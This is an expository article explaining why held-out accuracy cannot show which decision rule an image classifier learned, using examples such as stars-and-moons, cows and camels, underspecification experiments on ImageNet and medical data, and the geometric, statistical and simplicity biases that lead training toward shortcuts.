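# Why test accuracy on familiar data hides faults in neural-network vision, and how shifted test sets reveal them

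## What a held-out test measures

Image classification is the task of assigning a label, such as "cat" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Since the early 2010s, the most accurate programs for this task have been neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts their numerical settings, called parameters, using example images. Engineers usually judge a network by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on images from the same source as the training images but not used in training. A high score is good evidence about how the network will perform on further images from that source, but much weaker evidence about images from elsewhere. Researchers have found networks that score near 100% on held-out images and then fail on pictures that people find no harder. To study such failures, they build shifted test sets, which differ from the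 training data in a known way but still have well-defined correct answers.

### Training and scoring a network

Training starts with a collection of labeled images. The labels may come from human annotators or, in medicine, from laboratory tests. The network takes in an image and returns a score for each possible label. The training procedure compares these scores with the correct label and adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that the correct label scores higher next time. After many passes through the collection, the parameters stay fixed, and the network then applies a decision rule that maps images to answers. Nobody writes this rule down, because it exists only as the combined effect of the parameters, which often number in the millions.

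Before training, developers randomly divide the collection, usually into three sets (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). The network learns its parameters from the training set, developers monitor its progress on the validation set during training, and they use the test set only after training has ended. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the random split ensures that training and test images come from the same distribution, meaning the probabilities with which a source yields each image and label. Held-out accuracy is therefore also called "in-distribution" or "i.i.d." accuracy (for "independent and identically distributed").

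The experiments on shifted test sets involve several kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image in each layer, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns. ResNet-50, which has fifty layers, is a common example. A recurrent network applies the same operation repeatedly to its own state, so it can work in steps, for example along a line. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches. Each layer updates the description of every patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, so distant parts of the image can affect each other directly. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Scoring is much the same for all of these networks, except that with a VLM someone has to decide which written answers count as correct.

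### Overfitting

A high score on training images doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful, because a program can get those images right by memorising them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that stores every training image with its label and looks up the label when given that image again. Its training accuracy is perfect, but it can only guess the label of a new image. If there are ten equally common labels, it will be right about 10% of the time.

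Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a similar numerical example. Suppose a school has 2n students, and a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n students, sampled at random, and may choose any mapping from ID numbers to answers, so it can always find one that fits the sample perfectly. But the sample covers at most half of the school, and the learner has a one-in-two chance of being wrong about each of the other students. The expected error over all students is therefore at least ½ × 0 + ½ × ½, or one quarter.

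Overfitting occurs when a rule fits peculiarities of the training images that do not recur in other images from the same source. Deep networks are flexible enough for this to be a real danger. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that they can learn even randomly assigned labels for large collections of data, although they usually generalise well on practical problems. A developer can therefore learn very little from perfect training accuracy. A held-out test exposes overfitting because memorised answers do not help with new images, which leaves a wide gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy.

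Theorists have also tried to derive guarantees about performance on new data from performance on the training data alone. For deep networks, the classical guarantees would require "perhaps trillions or more" examples, by the textbook's estimate, though thousands often suffice in practice. Practitioners mostly do without such guarantees and test the trained network on held-out data.

### The guarantee behind the score

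Let A be a network's true accuracy, the probability that it answers correctly on a new image from the source, and let Â be its measured accuracy on n test images. Nobody can observe A directly. Once the network is fixed, however, each test image works like the toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability A, and the test amounts to estimating the bias of that coin from n tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the estimate is likely to stray. In the two-sided form that Seldin gives, for any margin t,

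P(|Â − A| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin of error, t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 10,000 test images, this is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. Measured and true accuracy differ by more than about 1.4 percentage points with probability at most 5%. A measured accuracy of 97% has an interval from 95.6% to 98.4%. The 5% reflects the random choice of test images. If the developers collected many test sets of this size, measured accuracy would be off by more than the margin on at most about one in twenty.

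*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) writes the same margin as 1.358/√n, where n is the number of images in the test set. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a test set of 100 images has a margin of 13.6 points.

The bound has to hold for every value of A, so it is looser than necessary for very accurate networks. The outcomes of single test images vary less when A is close to 0 or 1, and *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calls the bound "extremely loose" there. At a true accuracy of 99%, two standard deviations of Â on 10,000 images are only 0.2 percentage points. Sampling luck is therefore a poor explanation when a network scores 99% on one large test set and 60% on another.

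The inequality applies to a classifier that the developers fixed before they drew the test images, so it does not automatically cover accuracy on the training data. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, applies a bound of this type to training accuracy after adding a penalty for having chosen the classifier on the same sample. The test images must also be independent of one another, since ten nearly identical frames from one video carry less information than ten separate photographs.

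Repeated use of a test set also weakens the guarantee. If M networks, all fixed in advance, take the same test, the probability that at least one gets a misleading score can be up to M times as large, so the right-hand side of the inequality becomes 2M exp(−2nt²). For a thousand networks and 10,000 images, the 5% margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. The problem is more serious when researchers design each new network after seeing how the last one scored, because the later networks then depend on the test images. Seldin holds that many popular public datasets are "heavily overfitted" for this reason, while *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests that the theoretical worst cases may be too pessimistic. Either way, the remedy is a fresh test set from the same source.

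The remaining condition is that future images must come from the same distribution as the test images, and a fresh test set of that kind does not help with this. A random split ensures that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, but it does not ensure that future images will. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but was useless in a real car. Hoeffding's inequality still held, but its guarantee covered only images from the engine. Castro and colleagues warn that in medicine, differences between the development data and the clinic often break the condition, and that images arriving after deployment have no verified labels, so a loss of accuracy may be difficult or impossible to measure.

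### Ways in which a distribution can shift

If X is an image and Y is its label, the distribution of labelled images factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X). P(X) is how often the source yields each image, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the image, which is in effect the labelling rule. Distribution shift is any difference between the P(X, Y) that produced the training data and the one that produces the images a network receives later. Images from the changed source are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

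Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes between training and test, but the labelling rule, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives the example of PACS, a dataset in which the training pictures of dogs are photographs, artworks and cartoons, and the test pictures are sketches, which are still labelled as dogs. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), covariate shift is common in medical imaging because scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations differ.

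Under label shift, the proportions of the labels, P(Y), change, while the distribution of images within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, pneumonia may be more common in one season than in another, while healthy and diseased lungs each look the same on chest X-rays in both. The change in proportions can still alter the best answer for an ambiguous image. If a faint shadow appears on 20% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without, and half of the patients have pneumonia, a patient with a shadow has the disease with probability two thirds. If only a tenth of the patients have pneumonia, that probability falls to 18%. When the image determines the label with certainty, the best answer doesn't depend on the proportions, and the same change can be described as both covariate shift and label shift.

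The labelling rule can also change, which many authors call concept shift. Here P(Y|X) differs even if the images are the same. Two hospitals may instruct their radiologists differently on where the edge of a brain tumour lies, so the same scan receives two different outlines. A network trained on outlines from one hospital learns that hospital's practice, and its outlines will count as wrong at the other. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes an extreme case in which all cats are suddenly called dogs and all dogs cats. No learning method could detect or adapt to this change from the images alone.

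In practice, a change of data source often combines several shifts. Castro and colleagues imagine a tumour-outlining model developed on research scans, mostly of older patients, from a powerful 3-tesla MRI scanner. A clinic then uses the model with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The image quality changes, and so do the typical size and appearance of the brains and how common each tumour type is.

Covariate shift is the most useful of these for testing vision networks, because the labelling rule stays the same and a wrong answer therefore counts as the network's error. But if the training source never yields sketches, its distribution contains no P(Y|X) for them, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of a change in the labelling rule fail in such cases. The claim that the rule has stayed the same then depends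 on people's agreement about what a sketch shows, which comes from outside the training data.

The term "OOD" also covers two different abilities. OOD generalisation means answering correctly on shifted images. The sketched dog still has a correct label among those the network knows, so success is measured by accuracy. OOD detection means flagging an image as foreign, and success depends on separating foreign images from familiar ones, whatever label the network would have given them. Detection is the more sensible goal when none of the available labels would be right. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a network trained to recognise one set of handwritten characters that then receives a character from outside that set. A network could flag every sketch as unusual and still be unable to identify which ones show dogs. Shifted test sets like PACS measure generalisation.

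### What the score leaves open

Even when there is no shift and every condition holds, the guarantee covers only how often the answers are right. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any fixed classifier, however it reaches its answers. If an object's position in the picture always goes with its label in the source data, a network that classifies by shape and one that classifies by position can earn identical scores, with identical margins of error. Geirhos and colleagues observe that no test on data from the same source can tell such rules apart. A high held-out score is good evidence that the network has not merely memorised its training images, but it doesn't show which of the remaining rules produced the score.

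## Why held-out accuracy cannot identify the rule a network learned

Developers seldom stop at the claim that a network answers 97% of the images from one source correctly. They usually go on to say that it recognises objects, traces contours or detects pneumonia. The argument against taking this step on the strength of the score alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several decision rules fit the training images and the held-out images equally well.
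2. Held-out accuracy cannot separate rules that agree on those images.
3. The claim that a network recognises objects, or traces contours, also concerns images beyond those data.
4. The score therefore does not support the claim.

Rules that give the same answer on every held-out image get the same accuracy and the same result on any other measure computed from those answers, such as the false-alarm rate. Two rules can also reach the same accuracy while erring on different images, which would show up in an image-by-image comparison of their answers but not in their accuracy scores.

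The claims go beyond the data because people care about a dataset mainly as a sample of something larger. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual example. Its makers intended it to measure object recognition, and Geirhos and colleagues warn against confusing performance on such a dataset with the underlying ability. Someone who says that a network recognises cows expects it to recognise a cow on a beach, whether or not the dataset contains one.

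A high held-out score is evidence against every rule that would have scored badly, so it makes the intended rule more likely. But it makes every rival rule that fits the data more likely by the same factor. Suppose someone judges beforehand that a network is three times as likely to learn a shape rule as a position rule, and that both rules would score 100%. After the network scores 100%, the odds are still three to one. Those odds depend on the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever in its architecture and training makes it learn one fitting rule rather than another. This limit of held-out accuracy therefore does not show whether any given network has learned a shortcut, which is a rule that succeeds on held-out data but fails on shifted data where the intended rule would succeed.

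Whether several rules fit the data is an empirical question, easiest to check on a dataset simple enough for someone to write the rules down.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues made such a dataset from 200-by-200-pixel pictures, each showing a star or a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. They trained a fully connected network on 2,000 pictures of each shape. In this kind of network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can easily use information about position. The network classified all the training pictures correctly and was also accurate on new pictures that followed the same arrangement.

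The researchers then made 2,000 test pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere. Accuracy fell to 51.0%. A rule based only on location would average 50% on these pictures, because half of the shapes land in the other shape's quarters. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 3.0 points for 2,000 images, so we would expect this result from a network that had learned only location. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the researchers, points out that location and shape were equally valid solutions for the training data. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape, although people have a strong intuition that shape is what matters.

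A convolutional network trained on the same pictures scored 100% on both the training set and the test pictures with random positions. It averages each filter's response over the whole picture before classifying, which discards most information about position. So two networks with perfect training scores had learned rules that disagreed on about half of the test pictures.

The convolutional network may not have learned shape. The moons were smaller than the stars, so a rule that counts white pixels would also succeed wherever the shapes appear. Geirhos and colleagues note that this rule would fail on a test set with randomised sizes. Their experiment varied only position, so it ruled out location as the network's rule but not pixel counting.

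### A taxonomy of decision rules

The same paper sorts decision rules into four nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, including those that do not fit the training images. One such rule answers "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel. Since every picture does, the rule always answers "star" and is right half the time.

The rules that fit the training images are a subset of this set. Some of them overfit and fail on held-out images. The rest form a smaller set that also passes the held-out test. For the stars and moons, this smaller set includes rules based on location, on the number of white pixels and on shape. The innermost set is the intended solution, which keeps working when positions and sizes change. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the held-out test but lie outside the innermost set.

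Only a shifted test can rule out shortcuts, and it rules out only the ones that its shift breaks, which is why random positions excluded location but not counting. With real photographs, nobody can list the possible shortcuts. For complex problems, developers also cannot compare the trained network with a written version of the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues consider such rules "mostly impossible to formalise", and that difficulty is why people use machine learning for these problems.

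Animal researchers met the same difficulty long before. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to learn their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were in fact telling the paints apart by smell. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats' apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared. Colour and odour always went together in the original maze, so no number of further trials in it could have shown which of them the rats were using.

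The story rests on a personal communication from one scientist, Nicholas Rawlins, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for it. Comparative psychologists call the problem unintended cue learning, and they have a maxim for it, Morgan's Canon, which is that an animal's behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process when a simpler one would account for it. Geirhos and colleagues propose the same caution for neural networks. Under this maxim, anyone who favours the more complex explanation has to supply evidence for it, but the simpler explanation may still be false.

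### When the shortcut scores higher

In the stars-and-moons data, the shortcut had no exceptions, so it was as accurate as the intended rule. Correlations in photographs usually do have exceptions, but a shortcut can still be more accurate than the intended rule. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) discusses a standard example, a network that has to tell cows from camels. Photographs mostly show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a network can do well by looking at the background.

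Suppose 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A background rule labels images with grass "cow" and images with sand "camel". A shape rule uses the animal's outline and mislabels 8% of images, whatever the background. The two rules score as follows on three test sets:

| Test images | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out: 95% of animals on their usual background | 95% | 92% |
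| Balanced: half of each species on grass, half on sand | 50% | 92% |
| Reversed: all cows on sand, all camels on grass | 0% | 92% |

If a share q of the animals stand on their usual background, the background rule scores q, while the shape rule scores 92% whatever q is. The background rule therefore scores higher only when q exceeds 92%. On images from the source, it scores three points higher, so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick it, even though the shape rule is the one that recognises cows. Testing on more images from the source would only make the developer surer of the choice, because the background rule really is more accurate there.

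A network that used both cues would not necessarily do better on the shifted sets. The two rules disagree on 12.2% of the held-out images. On 7.6% of the held-out images the background is right and shape is wrong (0.95 × 0.08), and on 4.6% shape is right and the background is wrong (0.05 × 0.92). If each cue indicates only "cow" or "camel", the most accurate policy is to follow the background whenever they conflict, which is the same as using the background rule alone. A shape cue that also indicated how clear the outline was could improve on this, but training for accuracy on this source would still reward giving the background heavy weight.

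About 500 of the 10,000 held-out images show an animal on the unusual background. The background rule gets all of these wrong, while the shape rule gets 92% of them right. If someone has recorded the backgrounds, scoring these images separately reveals the shortcut, which the overall average hides. This check is impossible with the stars-and-moons data, because no training or held-out picture has a star in a moon's place.

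### Underspecification

The difference between the two examples affects what developers can do. In the cow-and-camel case, the wrong rule has the higher held-out accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of conflict a structural failure. In the stars-and-moons case, both rules have the same held-out accuracy, which they call underspecification. They apply the term to a pipeline, the whole procedure that developers follow to train and validate a model. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

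Researchers can test this directly by running one training pipeline many times and changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the images. They can then compare the resulting models on held-out images and in tests on shifted images, which D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests. If the data and the procedure together determined a single rule, the models would agree on both kinds of images.

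For ImageNet, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the seed. They also studied 30 larger convolutional networks, called BiT networks. All 30 started from the same network, which Google had trained on JFT-300M, an internal collection of about 300 million images, and differed only in the seed and starting values of a final stage of training on ImageNet. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains distorted copies of the ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

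| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 networks had almost the same accuracy on held-out images, but their accuracies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such networks should be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images and about half a point apart on ordinary ones. Luck in the choice of test images can't explain much of this spread, since all the networks were tested on the same images.

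The spread was much smaller on the brightness test and on ObjectNet. On ObjectNet, though, networks with similar scores still disagreed on many images. On average, two of the ResNet-50 networks disagreed on about 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet images from the classes that the two datasets share, and on about 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Lower accuracy alone explains some of this increase, because two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong.

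These results support a modest form of the first premise. One pipeline produced models that tied on held-out data and differed elsewhere, sometimes by a lot. But accuracy fell from 76% to about 20% on pixelated images in all 50 networks, and none came close to recognising objects regardless of pixelation. Changing the seed explains the differences between the networks, but it doesn't explain this shared drop.

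D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment on two medical tasks, with ten networks for each. The first task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The stress test used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks differed more from one another on this camera than on the familiar ones. Two of them estimated the probability of disease about equally reliably on every familiar camera type, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one. Held-out results would have given a clinic no reason to prefer either network, although one could serve its patients worse if the clinic changed cameras.

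The second task was to identify skin conditions from photographs, and the researchers compared accuracy across skin types. Networks that matched in overall accuracy again differed on particular skin types, but the researchers treated this analysis as exploratory. For both tasks, they reported the spread between networks, with significance tests, but did not tabulate the accuracies. The medical results therefore show that the choice of seed can matter, but not how many diagnoses it would change.

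A model's behaviour after deployment can vary between training runs even when developers have dealt with poorly curated data and mismatches between the training problem and the application, according to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary of the same work.

### Disputes over which rule is intended

A critic may reply that calling a rule a shortcut only expresses disappointment with it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In statistics, the related term "spurious correlation" means a correlation that is not causal, because it arises by chance or because a third factor influences both quantities. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term in other ways. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers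 a correlation was spurious if it failed to generalise to new data, and in 104 if it was irrelevant to the task. Eighty papers defined it by social or ethical harm, and 53 by what a human would use. Many papers fell into more than one category.

These criteria can lead to different explanations of the same failure. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's appearance varied between hospitals, as did the rate of pneumonia. Bell and Wang ask whether the fault was that the network used an irrelevant feature, failed at new hospitals, reasoned unlike a physician or endangered patients. The answer affects the remedy. A developer worried about relevance might crop out the token, while one worried about generalisation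 would collect scans from more hospitals.

Each criterion also has its own difficulties. Many studies treat the background of a photograph as irrelevant, but what counts as relevant often depends more on the list of labels than on the picture. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench. ImageNet has a class for the fish but none for the angler, so only the fish counts as relevant. Generalisation is also an unclear criterion unless researchers specify which new data they mean, and they rarely do. No correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make every correlation spurious. Human-likeness is hard to define because psychologists do not have a complete account of human vision, and some findings about it vary between cultures. In medicine, people may also want a network to outperform physicians by using signs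 that physicians miss.

The critics are right that no property of the data alone makes a rule a shortcut. A rule is a shortcut only relative to a claim about what the network can do, and the person making that claim can be asked to spell it out. If a company says that its network recognises cows anywhere, then cows on sand are a fair test. They may not be if the company claims only to sort photographs from one farm. Where nobody has stated a claim, researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a network has failed. But whether two rules agree on a set of images doesn't depend on any such claim, so the criticism does little damage to the argument.

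### Shortcuts that keep working

A shortcut may also seem harmless if a network will only ever be given images like those it was trained on, and this is largely right. In the cow-and-camel example, the background rule is the more accurate one as long as 95% of the animals stay on their usual ground. In an example from Bell and Wang, brightness at night correlates with the range of the tides because both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the beach would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, so it might predict the tides fairly well.

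A held-out test gives no evidence that future images will match the test images. Astronomy provides evidence that future tides will follow past patterns, but nothing comparable guarantees that hospitals will keep the same tokens, cameras and mix of patients.

A rule can also have high average accuracy and still fail on the cases that matter. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 90% of the patients have pneumonia at the first and 10% at the second. A rule that identifies the hospital from the token alone, and answers "pneumonia" for the first and "healthy" for the second, is right 90% of the time. But it misses every case of pneumonia at the second hospital and gives a false alarm for every healthy patient at the first. Because it gives the same answer for every patient at a hospital, it can't help a doctor at either one decide whom to treat. The pooled test images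 have the same distribution as the training data, but each doctor sees patients from only one hospital, where the distribution is different.

The background rule's errors likewise all fall on animals on unusual ground, so a farmer whose cattle graze on dry, sandy land gets wrong answers every time, even if average accuracy is high. If every user's images resemble the training data, the shortcut is harmless in practice. It is still false that the network recognises cows, but its users may not need that to be true.

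### Larger datasets

Adding images from the same source cannot remove a shortcut, although the other common reply is that shortcuts come from small datasets and will disappear as the datasets grow. Four million stars-and-moons pictures would contain no more stars in the top left quarter than 4,000 did, and a million photographs of cows and camels would still show 95% of the animals on their usual ground. The extra images would reduce overfitting, but they would contain the same correlation because it comes from the source.

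Images from more varied sources can help. If collectors added enough cows on beaches and camels in meadows that only 90% of the animals appeared on their usual backgrounds, the shape rule, at 92%, would be more accurate than the background rule, and held-out accuracy would rank them correctly. But the collectors have to vary the right thing, and some shortcuts are hard to anticipate. Geirhos and colleagues mention predictive patterns in images that are almost invisible to people. They judged in 2020 that adding data rarely removed the opportunities for shortcuts. The Gradient made the same point about ImageNet, where background or texture often identifies an object as well as its shape does. In 2026, Bell and Wang still wrote that classifiers trained on photographs rarely do as well on sketches of the same objects.

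D'Amour and colleagues' BiT networks were first trained on about 300 million images, compared with about one million in ImageNet. They did far better than the ResNet-50 networks on every stress test, scoring 46% against 9% on images with altered contrast and 52% against 26% on ObjectNet. They were also larger, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement. Yet their accuracies still varied about twenty times as much from run to run on the contrast test as on held-out images. All 30 started from the same trained network, so this figure probably understates how much they would have differed if each had been trained separately from the start.

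## Why training settles on shortcuts

A network learns a shortcut when an unintended feature in the training data predicts the labels and the network has an inductive bias that leads training to use that feature. Both networks trained on the stars-and-moons pictures could have used location to predict the labels, but only the fully connected network's inductive bias led it to do so.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the opportunity for a shortcut as a link between the label and a nuisance, such as the background of an animal photograph. The paper assumes that an animal and a background combine to produce an image in the same way in every dataset. Only the probability of each background given the animal changes, so 95% of the cows in one dataset may stand on grass, but only half of those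 in another. A single dataset shows only one version of these probabilities, so it can't show which links will change. In X-ray data, the nuisance may be a trace of how a hospital takes its images, which datasets rarely record but convolutional networks easily learn.

Training for accuracy favours the background when it predicts the label better than shape does. But networks also use backgrounds when shape determines the label perfectly, and this inductive bias is harder to explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) try to explain it in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*.

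### A task that should be easy

They studied tasks that ruled out the known explanations for failure. In these tasks, the intended feature alone determines the label, and its distribution is the same in training and testing. The spurious feature is a separate input, takes only two values in training, and carries no information about the intended feature once the label is known.

The linear classifier computes the score wx + vs, where x measures the animal's shape and s is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A positive score means "cow" and a negative score means "camel". Training sets the weights w and v, and the classifier uses the background whenever v is not zero.

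In the simplest version, x is 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and a share p of the animals stand on their usual ground, which is grass for cows and sand for camels. The data consist of four distinct points, one for each pairing of animal and ground. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. Theorists had proved that on separable data, under some conditions, gradient descent eventually reaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. For these four points, that classifier gives the background no weight (v = 0), however strong the correlation is. The theory therefore seemed to imply that training would ignore the background.

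### Geometric skew

Some real animals are easier to recognize by shape than others. To compare classifiers, suppose we require every training animal to score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The distance from the boundary to the nearest point is then at least 1 divided by the norm of the weights, √(w² + v²), so the max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest norm. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to fit real image data grows with the number of images. They suspected, but did not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

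Most of the training images show animals on their usual ground, and a small minority show them elsewhere. Because the minority is small, a classifier that uses shape can fit it with a small weight norm (the overall size of its weights), but needs a larger norm to fit the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew.

Suppose, for example, that x is 2 for most cows but only 0.5 for a few hard ones, and that camels have the same values with a minus sign. If ten cows in a thousand are hard and 5% of cows stand on sand, there is about a 60% chance that no hard cow stands on sand (0.95¹⁰). Suppose that none does, and that no hard camel stands on grass.

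A classifier that uses only shape needs w = 2 to give the hard cows a score of 1, so its norm is 2. A classifier that also uses the background has to satisfy two conditions:

- 0.5w + v ≥ 1, for hard cows on grass
- 2w − v ≥ 1, for cows on sand

The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are w = 0.8 and v = 0.6, with a norm of 1. Shape alone separates the training animals perfectly, but adding the background doubles the margin from 0.5 to 1, so the max-margin classifier uses it. A new hard cow on sand scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2 and is misclassified as a camel. If 1% of animals are hard, the error rate on held-out images is only 0.05%, but reversing all the backgrounds raises it to 1%.

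The damage grows as the minority shrinks. Let r be the norm that shape needs for the minority divided by the norm it needs for the whole set. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, up to small corrections,

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, v is at least 0.8, and changing an animal's background to the opposite one lowers its score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an animal whose score was 1. As r approaches 1, v must approach 0. The bounds are loose. In the example above, where r is 0.25, they allow any value of v from 0 to 3. The researchers meant them to show the direction of the effect rather than its exact size.

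### Statistical skew

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, yet gradient descent still gives weight to the background if training stops after a finite time. At the start, every animal contributes equally to the weight updates, so the shape weight grows at a rate of 1 and the background weight grows at a rate of p − (1 − p), or 0.9 when p is 95%.

Later training does little to undo this. For a standard loss, the exponential loss, Nagarajan and colleagues solved for the weights exactly. If both start at zero and t is the training time, then

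w + v = ln(1 + 2pt) and w − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

With p = 0.95, these formulas give the following values.

| Training time t | Shape weight w | Background weight v | v/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The background weight rises steadily towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 here. Its relative importance declines only because the shape weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of time. If p is 50%, the background weight stays at zero throughout. The imbalance in the number of examples, called statistical skew, slows the approach to the max-margin classifier.

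In this example the classifier still gets all four points right, because w is always larger than v. But it fails if the background becomes strong enough. At t = 100, a background about 2.7 times as strong as in training reverses the answer for animals on unusual ground.

### Experiments with images

To look for geometric skew in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues added coloured lines to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own line pattern, which appeared on half of its training images. When the researchers broke the link between class and pattern in the test images, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points or more.

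They also trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs on 18,000 pictures, all bluish except for about 20 greenish ones. Colour was not correlated with species, but accuracy still fell by about 20 points or more when all the test pictures were greenish. Their explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels is a copy of the picture, which turns into a negative when the picture is greenish. A network can therefore use this difference to classify nearly all the training pictures, but it is misleading on the test pictures. Checking the colours against the labels would not have revealed this shortcut. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were greenish.

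To test the effect of statistical skew, the researchers copied images, which changes the number of examples but not their geometry. They started with 30,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and made two versions of each, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it opposed. This gave a control set of 60,000 images with neither skew. They then added copies of the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. A fully connected network trained on the enlarged set was less accurate under shifts in the spurious feature than one trained on the control set, though both sets contained the same distinct images. A similar experiment with a ResNet on CIFAR-10 gave the same result.

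The CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set was not completely robust either, and the researchers suspected further causes specific to neural networks. They argue that the two skews probably cover every way a linear classifier can fail on these easy tasks. The experiments show that the skews also contribute to failure in deep networks, but not how much of that failure the skews explain.

### Simplicity, predictivity and availability

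Training may also settle on shortcuts because it favours simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) treats a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows. In its example of telling white swans from bears, a single colour threshold classifies everything correctly except polar bears, whereas shape needs a more complicated boundary.

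The researchers tested this bias on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. After training the networks, they shuffled one half among the test images and measured how well the networks' scores still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the digits reduced this measure to 0.5, while shuffling the vehicles left it at 1. The networks had learned nothing usable from the vehicles, even though the vehicles predicted the label perfectly.

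Shah and colleagues added noise to the simplest feature in a synthetic dataset so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while more complex features could give 100%. The networks still relied only on the simplest one. Simplicity bias can therefore keep training from finding the most accurate rule, which lowers held-out accuracy too. Shah and colleagues showed this on datasets they had built for the purpose and only conjectured that it holds more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can do harm even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, if one group's images are more complex for the model than another's.

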